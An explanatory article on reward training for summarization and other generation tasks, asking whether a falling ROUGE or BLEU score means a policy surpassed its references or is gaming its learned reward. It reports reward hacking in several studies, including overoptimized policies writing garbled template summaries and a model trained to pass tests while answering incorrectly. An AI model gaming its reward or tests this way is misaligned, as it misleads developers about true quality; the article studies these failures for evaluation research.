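# When a reference score falls during reward training: better than the labels, or gaming the reward?

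## Two explanations for a falling score

Generative models produce summaries, translations, photo captions, pictures and computer code. Developers usually judge these outputs in one of two ways. They can compare an output with an example that a person made for the same input, called the reference or label, and compute a reference metric, a score that rises as outputs get closer to the references. Or they can ask people which of several outputs they prefer. Asking people about every output costs too much, so developers train a second model to predict the preferences. They then train the generative model, called the policy in this setting, to score higher on this learned reward.

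During training, the learned reward often climbs as intended while the policy's outputs match held-out references less and less closely. One explanation is that the model has surpassed the labels, so the weaker match is no loss. Its outputs now have higher true quality than the human examples, where true quality means whatever the developers actually want from the output. The other explanation is that the model is gaming the reward, raising it by exploiting errors in what was learned while true quality stays flat or drops. The two curves can look exactly alike in both cases, but a developer who accepts the first explanation will release the model, while one who accepts the second will discard the run or go back to an earlier version.

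### From references to a learned reward

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) laid out a training sequence that many later projects have followed. The team, working at OpenAI, wanted a model that summarizes Reddit posts. They started from 123,169 posts whose writers had added short summaries, which serve as the references.

The model first learns, through supervised learning, to give high probability to each reference, one word or word fragment at a time. This produces a competent summarizer with some built-in faults. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the training objective does not distinguish between an invented fact and a harmless choice among synonyms, and that it trains the model to imitate bad references as well as good ones.

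Next, hired labelers read a post with two candidate summaries and pick the better one. The candidates come from the policy, the supervised model, the references and various baselines. From these comparisons the researchers train the learned reward, a model that takes a post *x* and a summary *y* and returns a single number *r(x, y)*. Training minimizes, on average over all comparisons,

loss = −log σ( *r(x, preferred summary)* − *r(x, other summary)* )

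where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred summary scores 2 points higher than the other, the implied probability that people prefer it is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The references play no special part in this step, and the finished reward model needs none to score a new summary. Stiennon and colleagues did shift its scale so that the references average zero. A policy whose summaries average above zero has therefore beaten the references, provided that the reward model is right.

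The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy, which begins as a copy of the supervised model, writes a summary and receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts it so that highly rewarded summaries become more probable. The full reward is

*R(x, y)* = *r(x, y)* − β log[ π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*) ]

where π is the policy and π₀ the supervised model. The second term is a penalty for drifting away. Suppose the policy gives some summary 20 times the probability that the supervised model gave it. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, and with β at 0.05 the penalty takes 0.15 off the reward. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the log ratio is the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The penalty preserves some variety in the outputs, and it keeps them close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned to judge.

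The KL penalty does not make the reward correct. *Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on training with human feedback describes the penalty as the main tool developers have in practice, and distinguishes the problem it addresses from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, so testing it on held-out examples reveals the problem. A policy that exploits a reward model can score well on new inputs too, because the reward model makes the same mistakes there. Held-out references seem like a natural second check, and for text the usual method is to count the words an output shares with them.

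### How ROUGE and BLEU count shared words

*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced a family of metrics that score a summary by its overlap with a reference. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. A 1-gram is a single word, and "the bridge" is a 2-gram. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The metrics emphasize recall, the share of the reference that also appears in the output, although papers often report a blend of recall and precision.

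BLEU, the older metric, comes from machine translation and emphasizes precision, the share of the output that also occurs in the reference. Its designers at IBM, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, state its premise openly: a translation is better the closer it comes to a professional human one. With the standard settings,

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

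where p₁ to p₄ are the precisions for runs of one to four words. Each n-gram earns credit only as many times as it occurs in a reference, so repeating "the" eight times does not help. BP is a brevity penalty. It equals 1 for an output at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) for a shorter one, with *r* the length of the reference and *c* that of the output.

Suppose a news report describes how a flood damaged a bridge and the council then closed it. The reference summary is the eight-word sentence "the council closed the bridge after the flood".

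| Output | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-2 recall | ROUGE-L recall | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the council closed the bridge before the flood" | 7/8 = 0.88 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 7/8 = 0.88 | 0.59 |
| "the council closed the bridge" | 5/8 = 0.63 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 5/8 = 0.63 | 0.55 |
| "flooding forced the council to shut the bridge" | 4/8 = 0.50 | 2/7 = 0.29 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 0 |

The first output is false and gets the best score in every column. Its four precisions are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5. Their product is 1/8, whose fourth root is 0.59. The second output has perfect precision, and only the brevity penalty, e^(1 − 8/5) = 0.55, lowers its score. The third is true and complete, but it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, and one zero precision makes the product zero. In practice researchers reduce this effect by pooling the counts over a whole test set or by smoothing them.

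Both metrics are much more reliable when averaged over many outputs than when judged on a single sentence. On a Chinese–English test, Papineni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU and the ratings of English speakers, though they compared only five translators (three machines and two people). For individual texts, the agreement can be much weaker. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) examined 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles and found a rank correlation of only 0.29 between ROUGE-1 and human ratings. Fewer than half of the summaries that scored well on ROUGE were also rated good by people. This weak agreement matters for training because reinforcement learning uses the scores of individual outputs.

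### An answer key with sixty errors

A good output can miss its reference because it paraphrases it. It can also miss because the reference is wrong, which is easiest to study when every item has a single right answer. In a hypothetical answer key of 1,000 items, 60 answers are wrong. Model A is the model before reward training, and models B and C are two possible results of that training.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
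|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the 940 sound items | 900 | 920 | 885 |
| Right on the 60 faulty items | 10 | 55 | 5 |
| Key errors copied | 40 | 2 | 37 |
| **Matches with the key** | **940** | **922** | **922** |
| **Truly right** | **910** | **975** | **890** |

The reference score falls from 94.0% to 92.2% for both B and C, although B has become much better than A and C has become worse. The reference score is the sum of the first and third rows, while true accuracy is the sum of the first and second, so the gap between them depends only on how a model answers the faulty items. A model that answered every item correctly would match the key on 940 items and have the same reference score as A.

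If we know how many errors the key contains, the score limits how many items a model could have gotten right. With 60 errors, a model with *m* matches is right on between *m* − 60 and *m* + 60 items. A, with 940 matches, could have been right on as few as 880, so a later model is certain to be worse only if it matches fewer than 820. The fall would have to exceed 120 items, twice the number of errors in the key, to prove a decline without further evidence, but the observed fall is 18.

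Adjudication, in which experts rule on the items where output and key disagree, separates the two models quickly. Each model disagrees with the key on 78 items. The experts would side with B on 55 of its 78 and with C on 5 of its 78. Adjudication would still slightly overstate C's accuracy. Adding the 5 to C's 922 matches gives 927, but C is right on only 890. The other 37 are errors it copied from the key, which the experts would not review. Checking a sample of the agreements as well would reveal such errors.

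### How far a fall should move the odds

The general form of the problem is a likelihood ratio. Before looking at the reference score, a developer holds some odds that the model has surpassed its labels rather than gamed its reward. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a fall:

odds after = odds before × P(fall | surpassing) / P(fall | gaming)

How much a falling score should shift belief between the two explanations depends only on the ratio of the probabilities of a fall under each. Suppose the score falls in 70% of runs that surpass the labels and in 80% of runs that game the reward. The ratio is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. Someone who began at even odds now puts the chance of surpassing at 47% instead of 50%, and someone who began at 3 to 1 in favor moves from 75% to 72%. Here the fall barely helps distinguish the two explanations, even though it is real and repeatable.

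There is good reason to expect a ratio near 1. The supervised model has learned to match the references, and reinforcement learning then moves the policy away from that model toward a different objective, so the policy will likely match the references less closely whether it improves or games the reward. But the ratio varies. A policy whose score falls to almost nothing is more likely to have broken than improved, and where experts have carefully checked the references, a model has little room to surpass them.

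Other observations are much stronger evidence. Suppose that experts who do not know which system wrote which text prefer the new outputs in 80% of surpassing runs and in 10% of gaming runs. That ratio is 8, and multiplying it by the earlier 0.875 turns even odds into 7 to 1, or 88%. If the judges instead share a weakness with the reward model, such as a taste for confident phrasing, they might prefer the new outputs in 60% of gaming runs as well. The ratio then drops to 1.33 and the final probability to 54%. A second judge helps to the extent that it does not make the same mistakes as the reward, so it is very important to find an independent evaluator.

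### Clear cases of surpassing and of gaming

In the board game Go, the rules are the independent evaluator. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves and using no human games. In each position, its neural network guided a search through possible continuations, which chose stronger moves than the network alone would have. The network was then trained to match the search's choices and predict the winner. The reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so there was no learned model of anyone's preferences to exploit.

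In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network of the same design for comparison, this one to predict the moves in human games. On a set of professional games, this supervised network's first choice matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions. The self-taught network scored lower on this reference metric, at 49.0% after three days, but it was beating the supervised network within the first 24 hours of training. A larger self-taught network matched the professionals' moves 51.3% of the time after 40 days, still below the supervised figure. DeepMind (2017) attributed the program's strength to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

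This comparison is between two networks, so it doesn't show a score falling during a single run, but it supports the same inference. The evidence is very strong because a program can hardly win games of Go by exploiting an error in the scoring. Summaries can't be scored by counting, as a finished Go board can.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes the opposite outcome. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check, such as a set of tests, replaces the learned reward. In one of the paper's experiments, the share of responses that passed the tests rose from 69.5% to 99.4% over a short training run, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Both shares moved in the same directions with all five random seeds. Among the starting model's responses that passed the tests, 56.2% were already wrong answers that exploited them, so the experiment shows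 training amplifying a behavior the model already had. It does not show how often such behavior arises.

Reference metrics have errors too, and a policy can game them in the same way. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a news summarizer with ROUGE-L as the reward. They then took summaries of 100 articles and had five people rate each summary from 1 to 10, without telling them which system had written it.

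| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L as reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both combined | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Paulus and colleagues compared three summarization models, and the one trained only on ROUGE had the highest average ROUGE-1 score but wrote the worst summaries. Its summary of a motor-racing report ended in fragments and single words such as "In" and "And", yet it scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the supervised model's more readable summary. When they added the supervised objective back in, the average ROUGE-1 fell by 1.29 points from its peak, but both human ratings rose above those of the other two models.

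Optimizing a word-matching score can have better results. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained much stronger language models to follow instructions, with BLEU as the only reward. On four benchmarks, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 44.6, against 45.9 for the same model trained on a learned reward and 34.3 for the untrained base. The quality of the references seems to matter a great deal. In a separate comparison, BLEU matched human preferences more than 72% of the time when a strong language model had written the single reference. When a weak model had written it, BLEU matched them only 60.9% of the time, less than the 65.1% achieved by always choosing the longer answer.

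### Changes of style and length

A third possibility is that the policy's style has changed while its content is as good as before. Its answers may match the references less often because they are longer, use different synonyms or have bullet points in place of paragraphs. Lambert compares three pairs of open models before and after preference tuning, on 16 shared prompts. The earlier versions tend to answer in a single block of prose. The tuned versions keep the same facts but put the definition first, followed by headers and numbered lists. Any n-gram metric would give the tuned answers a lower score against a reference written as plain prose.

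A fall is even less informative if a harmless change of style could also cause it. If surpassing the labels, gaming the reward and a harmless change of style are equally likely at first, and the score falls in 70%, 80% and 75% of those cases respectively, then their probabilities after a fall are 31%, 36% and 33%.

Length alone can change a reference metric's score. Böhm and colleagues cite evidence that, among summaries of 50 to 110 words or word fragments, longer ones get higher ROUGE scores. In their own comparison of three systems that select sentences from a news article, the one with the longest summaries had the highest ROUGE scores but the lowest human rating, 1.66 on a scale from 1 to 3. They think the effect of length explains this mismatch. The system they had trained on a learned reward wrote shorter summaries and had an average human rating of 2.52.

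In a second experiment, they kept the summarizer and changed only its reward, from ROUGE-L to one learned from human ratings. ROUGE-1 fell from 40.9 to 39.2, while the average human rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20. The study was small, with 20 articles and three raters. It compared the new summaries with the old ones, not with the references, so it shows that the summaries improved but not that they surpassed the labels. Some of the improvement came from less redundancy. Six summaries from the ROUGE-trained version contained redundant sentences, compared with two from the version trained on the learned reward. The averages don't show how much of the 1.7-point fall in ROUGE-1 came from better content and how much from rewording alone.

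Mixtures like this are probably normal. People judge content and presentation together, so a reward learned from their choices rises with both, and a policy trained on it will change both. Lambert calls style a real source of value to readers, and the tuned answers, with their headers, are easier to use, so even the word "harmless" is hard to apply precisely. The balance can also shift during a run. In simulations where the true reward is known, true quality typically improves at first, then declines while the learned reward keeps rising. This later stage is called overoptimization.

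The explanation can also differ between inputs at the same point in training. Suppose the average ROUGE score of 1,000 summaries has fallen by 3 points. In 300 of them, the content improved and the score fell by 4 points each. Another 500 express the same content in new words, and their scores fell by 2 points each. The remaining 200 exploit the reward, and their scores fell by 4 points each. If 200 had improved and 300 had exploited the reward, the average would still have fallen by 3 points.

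## Reddit summaries that people preferred to the references

OpenAI's work on Reddit summaries produced both outcomes. Its main policies had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised models they started from, yet people preferred the policies' summaries to the references. Another policy, optimized much further against an earlier reward model, wrote garbled text that people rejected. A developer could not have distinguished the two kinds of policy by their ROUGE scores, and the team did so by asking people.

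### Collecting 64,832 comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues took particular care over the labels because, in an earlier project of the same kind, the labelers had liked summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. This time the researchers first compared many summaries themselves and wrote instructions, then hired labelers through a freelancing platform and two labeling companies. During paid training, they sometimes told labelers immediately which summary they had chosen and why, and they kept only labelers who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

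Labelers first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story might miss. They then compared the summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The instructions gave the most weight to whether a summary captured the essence of the post, followed by clarity and accuracy, with conciseness ranked lower.

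The team collected labels in batches. After each batch, they retrained the reward model on all the labels so far and used it to train new policies, whose summaries went into later batches. The final dataset has 64,832 comparisons. The two main policies, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters (1.3B and 6.7B), each trained on a million summaries they generated themselves. The 1.3B policy ended 18 nats from its supervised starting point, and the 6.7B policy ended 14 nats from its own.

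### A lower ROUGE score and a 61% preference

For the human evaluation, every model generated its summaries by always choosing the most probable next token (a word or word fragment). The models trained on human feedback then scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the supervised models, but they scored higher when sampling was more random. Because the order depends on the sampling setting, the ROUGE difference is very weak evidence of which model is better.

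Labelers preferred the 1.3B feedback model's summaries to the references in 61% of comparisons. They preferred the summaries of a supervised model ten times as large in 43%, and those of the 6.7B feedback model in about 70%.

Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The feedback models scored higher than the supervised ones on all four, with the largest gain in coverage. Labelers gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the 6.7B feedback model's summaries, compared with 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size and 23% of the references.

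One of the published examples shows how a reference can score lower than a model's summary. A young man describes three dates and wonders whether the girl sees them as a relationship. His own summary, which serves as the reference, says "Feelings were obviously mutual". It received 4 out of 7 for accuracy, probably because the post doesn't support that certainty, while the 6.7B feedback model's summary received 7 on every scale. The man may well know more about the girl's feelings than he put in the post, but the labelers were judging how well a summary conveys the post, so even a true statement counts against the summary if the post doesn't contain it.

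### Taking length out of the comparison

The feedback models had learned to write summaries near the upper end of the allowed length. Longer summaries can hold more of the post, so some of the preference might reflect length alone. Stiennon and colleagues had prepared for this by keeping only references of 24 to 48 tokens, which ensured that the two groups overlapped in length. They then fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons, with two kinds of input: which policies wrote the summaries, and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. In effect,

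P(people prefer A to B) = σ( *a* − *b* + γ log(length of A / length of B) )

where *a* and *b* are the fitted strengths of the two policies and γ is the weight on length. Setting the length ratio to 1 makes the last term zero and leaves an estimate for summaries of equal length.

Suppose the policy's summaries are 25% longer than the references, γ is 1 and *a* − *b* is 0.62. The logarithm of 1.25 is 0.22, so the predicted preference is σ(0.84), or 70%. Without the length term it is σ(0.62), or 65%. The real correction for length was about the same size. It lowered the 6.7B model's preference rate by roughly 5 points, and people still favored the model's summaries over the references about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of the model's advantage over the supervised model.

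The regression assumes that extra length is worth the same for every policy. The team also plotted quality against length directly, and the 6.7B feedback model scored higher than both the supervised model and the references across the range of lengths. The correction may even be too strict, because when a longer summary is better for including an important fact, adjusting for length removes some real quality along with the bias.

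### Why ROUGE stopped helping

The team tested how often different measures correctly predicted which of two summaries written by the same model a labeler had picked. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Agreement with a labeler | 1.3B supervised | 6.7B supervised | 6.7B feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 69% | 71% | 60% |
| 6.7B reward model | 71% | 70% | 62% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 54% | 57% | 56% |
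| ROUGE | 58% | 57% | 50% |

ROUGE weakly predicted which of two summaries labelers preferred when the supervised models wrote them, and did no better than chance when the feedback model did. The feedback model's pairs were harder to judge, since labelers also agreed less with each other, but the reward model still did better than chance, and so did choosing the longer summary. ROUGE probably failed because training had removed many of the gross errors, such as missing the point of the post, that also lower word overlap with the reference. Labelers were then choosing between two competent summaries, and the reference's wording has little to do with which of them is better.

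These figures concern pairs from one model, so they don't directly measure how well ROUGE ranks different models. But ROUGE misranked the models in this project too, scoring the feedback models slightly below the supervised ones. It was also a poor target for optimization. When the researchers sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected with a reward model.

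### References with missing and invented facts

The team had the same kind of labelers rate summaries of news articles from CNN/DM, a standard dataset built from the CNN and Daily Mail websites. The references averaged 5.54 out of 7. The lead-3 baseline, which copies the article's first three sentences, averaged 6.23. Part of this gap came from length, because its summaries were about 50% longer than the references. After a linear adjustment to the references' average length, lead-3 still scored 5.68.

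The researchers suspected that the labelers had made a mistake, so they checked a sample of 143 comparisons. In 20 of these, labelers had rated lead-3 at least 3 points above the reference, while the reverse happened only 7 times. The researchers read the explanations for the 20 and found them sensible. Thirteen of the references left out a key point of the article, and ten contained information that the article did not. (Some had both faults.)

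Both faults arise because the references are bullet-point highlights from the news sites, written for readers who had already seen the headline. One article is about a Dutch company that hired pole-dancing robots to draw visitors to its London event. The reference mentions the robots' old car parts and the artist who built them, but not the company or the event. The reference got an overall score of 3, while the article's first three sentences got 7. A model that imitated such references perfectly would get a very high ROUGE score but write worse summaries than a program that copies each article's first three sentences.

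This audit covered news, and the Reddit references are probably better suited to their purpose. Copying sentences from the post did poorly there.

### The same method pushed too far

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far a policy could push the reward before the reward stopped reflecting human preferences. They trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties, using an earlier 1.3B reward model that had been trained on about three quarters as many comparisons. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the references.

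The summaries improved with light optimization against the reward model. As optimization continued, people liked them less and less, although the reward model predicted that people would like them more. Eventually its predictions became anti-correlated with human preferences, and the policies' summaries were worse than the references.

The researchers published eight summaries from a policy whose KL divergence from the supervised model was 250 nats. Spread over 48 tokens, this means the policy typically gave each token about 180 times the probability that the supervised model did. For the final 6.7B policy, at 14 nats, the factor is about 1.3. The posts range from a broken fridge to a wish to learn gymnastics, but the summaries follow nearly the same template. Someone "stubbornly" or "obsessively" does something, three question marks follow, the behavior is "negatively effecting" some part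 of life, and the text ends with insults and a plea such as "pls halp". The summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts. In the fridge example, a reader can work out that a landlord is putting off a repair.

The pleas for advice may come from a specific error in the reward. About two thirds of the posts in the dataset are about relationships, and many of their writers ask for advice, so a good summary often ends with a question. The researchers tested whether their reward models had learned this too broadly by adding "What should I do?" to the end of references from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories. A 1.3B reward model gave the altered version the higher score about 66% of the time. The 6.7B reward model made this mistake about a quarter of the time.

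The reward models had also learned a good deal about content. When someone swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7B model scored the original higher 97% of the time. But it undervalued improvements that shortened a summary, favoring these edits 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people. A reward model can pass many sensible tests and still have a few errors that a strongly optimized policy will exploit.

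Word overlap would also fall here. One of the eight references has fifteen words, and the garbled summary shares two of them, "work" and "replacement". But a developer could notice text like this without ROUGE. A policy that has just passed the peak is much harder to recognize, because its summaries may still read well. To address this, the team collected more labels on the outputs of these policies. The final reward models learned from more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries by policies trained on the earlier reward model.

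### Judges from the same pool

The same pool of labelers made both the training comparisons and the final evaluation. The 61% figure therefore shows that the policy learned to write summaries of new posts that these labelers prefer, but we need another reason to believe they preferred them for their quality.

The team's main evidence is how often labelers agreed with researchers. On pairs of summaries from the 1.3B supervised model, they agreed 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. In the final evaluation, labelers and researchers agreed 73% of the time. The labelers therefore applied the researchers' standard about as well as another researcher would have, which is good evidence that the earlier project's problem had not returned.

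Random labeling errors pull every result toward 50%, so they are unlikely to explain why people preferred the model's summaries to the references. If labelers pick the better summary 80% of the time and otherwise err at random, a 61% preference for the model's summaries would mean that they were better in about 68% of cases.

The labelers and researchers could agree because they share biases, such as a preference for confident phrasing. The researchers had also selected and trained the labelers to agree with them, which accounts for some of the 77% agreement and means the labelers were not independent evaluators.

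Agreement rates also depend on which pairs people see. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found one pair in the OpenAI data that split labelers 11 to 11 and another on which all 22 agreed. They trained reward models on sets of 2,000 comparisons with different levels of agreement. The model trained on a mixture of agreement levels was the most accurate on held-out comparisons. The scores of the model trained only on high-agreement pairs correlated much more strongly with expert ratings of factual consistency than the mixture model's did (a rank correlation of 0.75 against 0.35), but less strongly with ratings of coherence (0.35 against 0.54). A high agreement rate may therefore just mean that the pairs were easy to judge, or that they differed in ways that are easy to see.

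Accuracy is the most worrying candidate for a shared blind spot. Stiennon and colleagues published one difficult pair in which the first summary misstates the writer's feelings about trying on wedding dresses, and the second is entirely accurate but misses the main point. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) reported that training on human preferences sometimes made summaries less factual. For a LLaMA model on the Reddit data, an automatic factuality score fell by 1.2 points, to 90.2, a small decline on another imperfect metric. By contrast, OpenAI's labelers had rated the feedback models as more accurate than the supervised ones. Neither result comes from experts checking each claim.

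### A reproduction with a different judge

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, repeated the experiment with openly available models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four random seeds for each size. They trained on OpenAI's human comparisons but used a language model, GPT-3.5, as the final judge. It chose the best 6.9B policy's summaries over the references nearly 80% of the time. The policies also beat their supervised counterparts at every length, although their win rate rose with length. Huang and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3.5 was biased toward longer summaries or the longer ones were better.

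Two of the reproduction's 1B runs also gamed the reward. They moved about 50 and 85 nats from the supervised model and achieved higher total rewards, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. Their policies had begun to run words together without spaces, in strings as long as a sentence.

Comparing the reward models' choices with GPT-3.5's gave a warning before this training began, when there was no policy yet to evaluate. The 1B reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, less than chance, while the 6.9B models agreed 77% of the time. The gap was much smaller on held-out human comparisons, where the 1B models matched human choices 63% of the time and the 6.9B models 69%. GPT-3.5 is less clearly independent on matters of taste, because it was itself trained on human preferences and may favor some of the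 same qualities as the labelers.

### Against paid writers

Beating a Reddit user's quick summary of their own post is a modest achievement. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect a comparable set of carefully written summaries, so their experiment does not show whether supervised training on better references would have worked as well.

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, compared a model's summaries with better references than the originals. They paid freelance writers $4 per article to summarize 100 news articles in about 50 words each. Crowdworkers then rated the freelancers' summaries, the original references and summaries by Instruct Davinci, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions.

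| Summaries | Faithful to the article (share) | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |

The model's summaries did much better than the original references but only about as well as the writers' summaries. In a blind comparison of summaries with nearly equal average lengths, a separate group of annotators preferred the model's and the writers' equally often overall. A model can therefore surpass its labels without writing better than a competent person. The annotators hardly agreed on which summary was better in a given pair, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Individual annotators consistently preferred either the model or the writers, so the even result was an average of different tastes.

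Better references also made the metric somewhat more reliable. On BBC articles, where the original references are often unfaithful, systems with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to be less faithful, with a rank correlation of −0.27. When Zhang and colleagues used the freelancers' summaries as references instead, the correlation became clearly positive. Showing Instruct Davinci five of the original BBC references as examples also lowered its share of faithful summaries from 0.97 to 0.77.

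### ROUGE on current models

ROUGE remains the usual metric, and *References Matter* (2025) found it in 79% of the recent summarization papers it surveyed. The study scored systems against different references, using three datasets with several human summaries of each text. With a single reference, which is all most datasets have, changing the reference often changed which system scored best. Human summaries also score poorly against each other. Their average ROUGE-L on one news dataset was 28.5 out of 100, so a low score is normal for a good summary.

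For a second dataset, covering 12 genres, three graduate students rated summaries by people and by four language models, including Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, without knowing who or what had written each one. The models' summaries often got higher ratings than the human ones, though not on every criterion. ROUGE had little or no correlation with the ratings of individual model summaries, and adding more references did not help.

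The metric does better in some settings. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.55 between ROUGE-L and human judgments on SummEval, a collection of news summaries, but finds that word-overlap metrics fail badly on long documents. Most of the human ratings in SummEval are of summaries from systems built between 2017 and 2019, which had more of the obvious faults that word overlap can detect.

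## Simulations in which the true reward is known

Each point on a curve like the one for the Reddit summaries requires a new round of human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead of people. Its score counts as true quality by definition, so they could measure true quality as often as they liked and change one part of the setup at a time.

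### A reward model in place of people

The stand-in, or gold model, was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from an earlier OpenAI project. A language model wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and Gao and colleagues labeled the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way, set aside 10% for testing, and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to serve as proxies for the gold model, in the role of the learned reward. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and recorded both scores along the way, shifting each so that the starting policy averaged zero.

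The proxy is deliberately smaller than the gold model. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture fully, and a small proxy is limited in roughly the same way when it models a large gold model.

Gao and colleagues optimized the proxy score using either reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, or best-of-n. Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, samples *n* answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. A larger *n* means stronger optimization.

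With both methods the gold score rose, peaked and fell, much as human preference had for the Reddit summaries, while the proxy score kept rising. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

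### Formulas for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by *d*, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Averaged over many prompts, the gain in gold score, *R*, closely followed

best-of-n: *R(d)* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R(d)* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

where α and β are constants fitted to each setup. Roughly, α reflects how much quality the policy gains per unit of distance and β how quickly the reward model's errors eat into that gain. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000 and found that the formula still held. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

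For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2β*d*, which is zero at *d* = α/2β, where the gain peaks at α²/4β. The gain is back to zero at *d* = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log *d* − β, so the gain peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), with height β*d*. It is back to zero at *d* = exp(α/β), which is *e* times the distance and about 7.4 times the KL at the peak.

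For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from *n* alone:

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The formula above comes from ranking all possible answers by proxy score, where *u* is the percentile of the chosen answer, from 0 to 1. A single random answer has a density of 1 at every *u*, while the best of *n* has a density of *n u*^(*n*−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities, which works out to the formula. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound, although many papers had assumed it was exact. If a model can give only two answers, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large *n* is. The formula is close to the true value when the model rarely produces the same answer twice, as with long texts.

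Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25. (These values are invented.)

| *n* | KL (nats) | *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The curve is flat near its peak. Anything from 16 to 1,000 samples gets at least 90% of the possible gain, so a developer doesn't need to find the peak exactly. Losing the whole gain would take 24 million samples per prompt, more than anyone would use in practice. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced, and the KL divergence keeps growing as training goes on.

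### Why the gold score falls and doesn't just level off

A reward model can be wrong without causing any decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. The proxy still ranks all answers correctly, so best-of-n picks the same answers as it would with the true reward.

Random noise isn't enough either. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gain in gold score is then a fixed share of the gain in proxy score,

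share = Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the gold scores have three times the variance of the noise, a policy that gains 2 points on the proxy gains 1.5 points on the gold score. The proxy overstates the improvement, but more optimization always raises the gold score. So a developer who sees the learned reward rise faster than an independent evaluator's score does not yet have proof of gaming.

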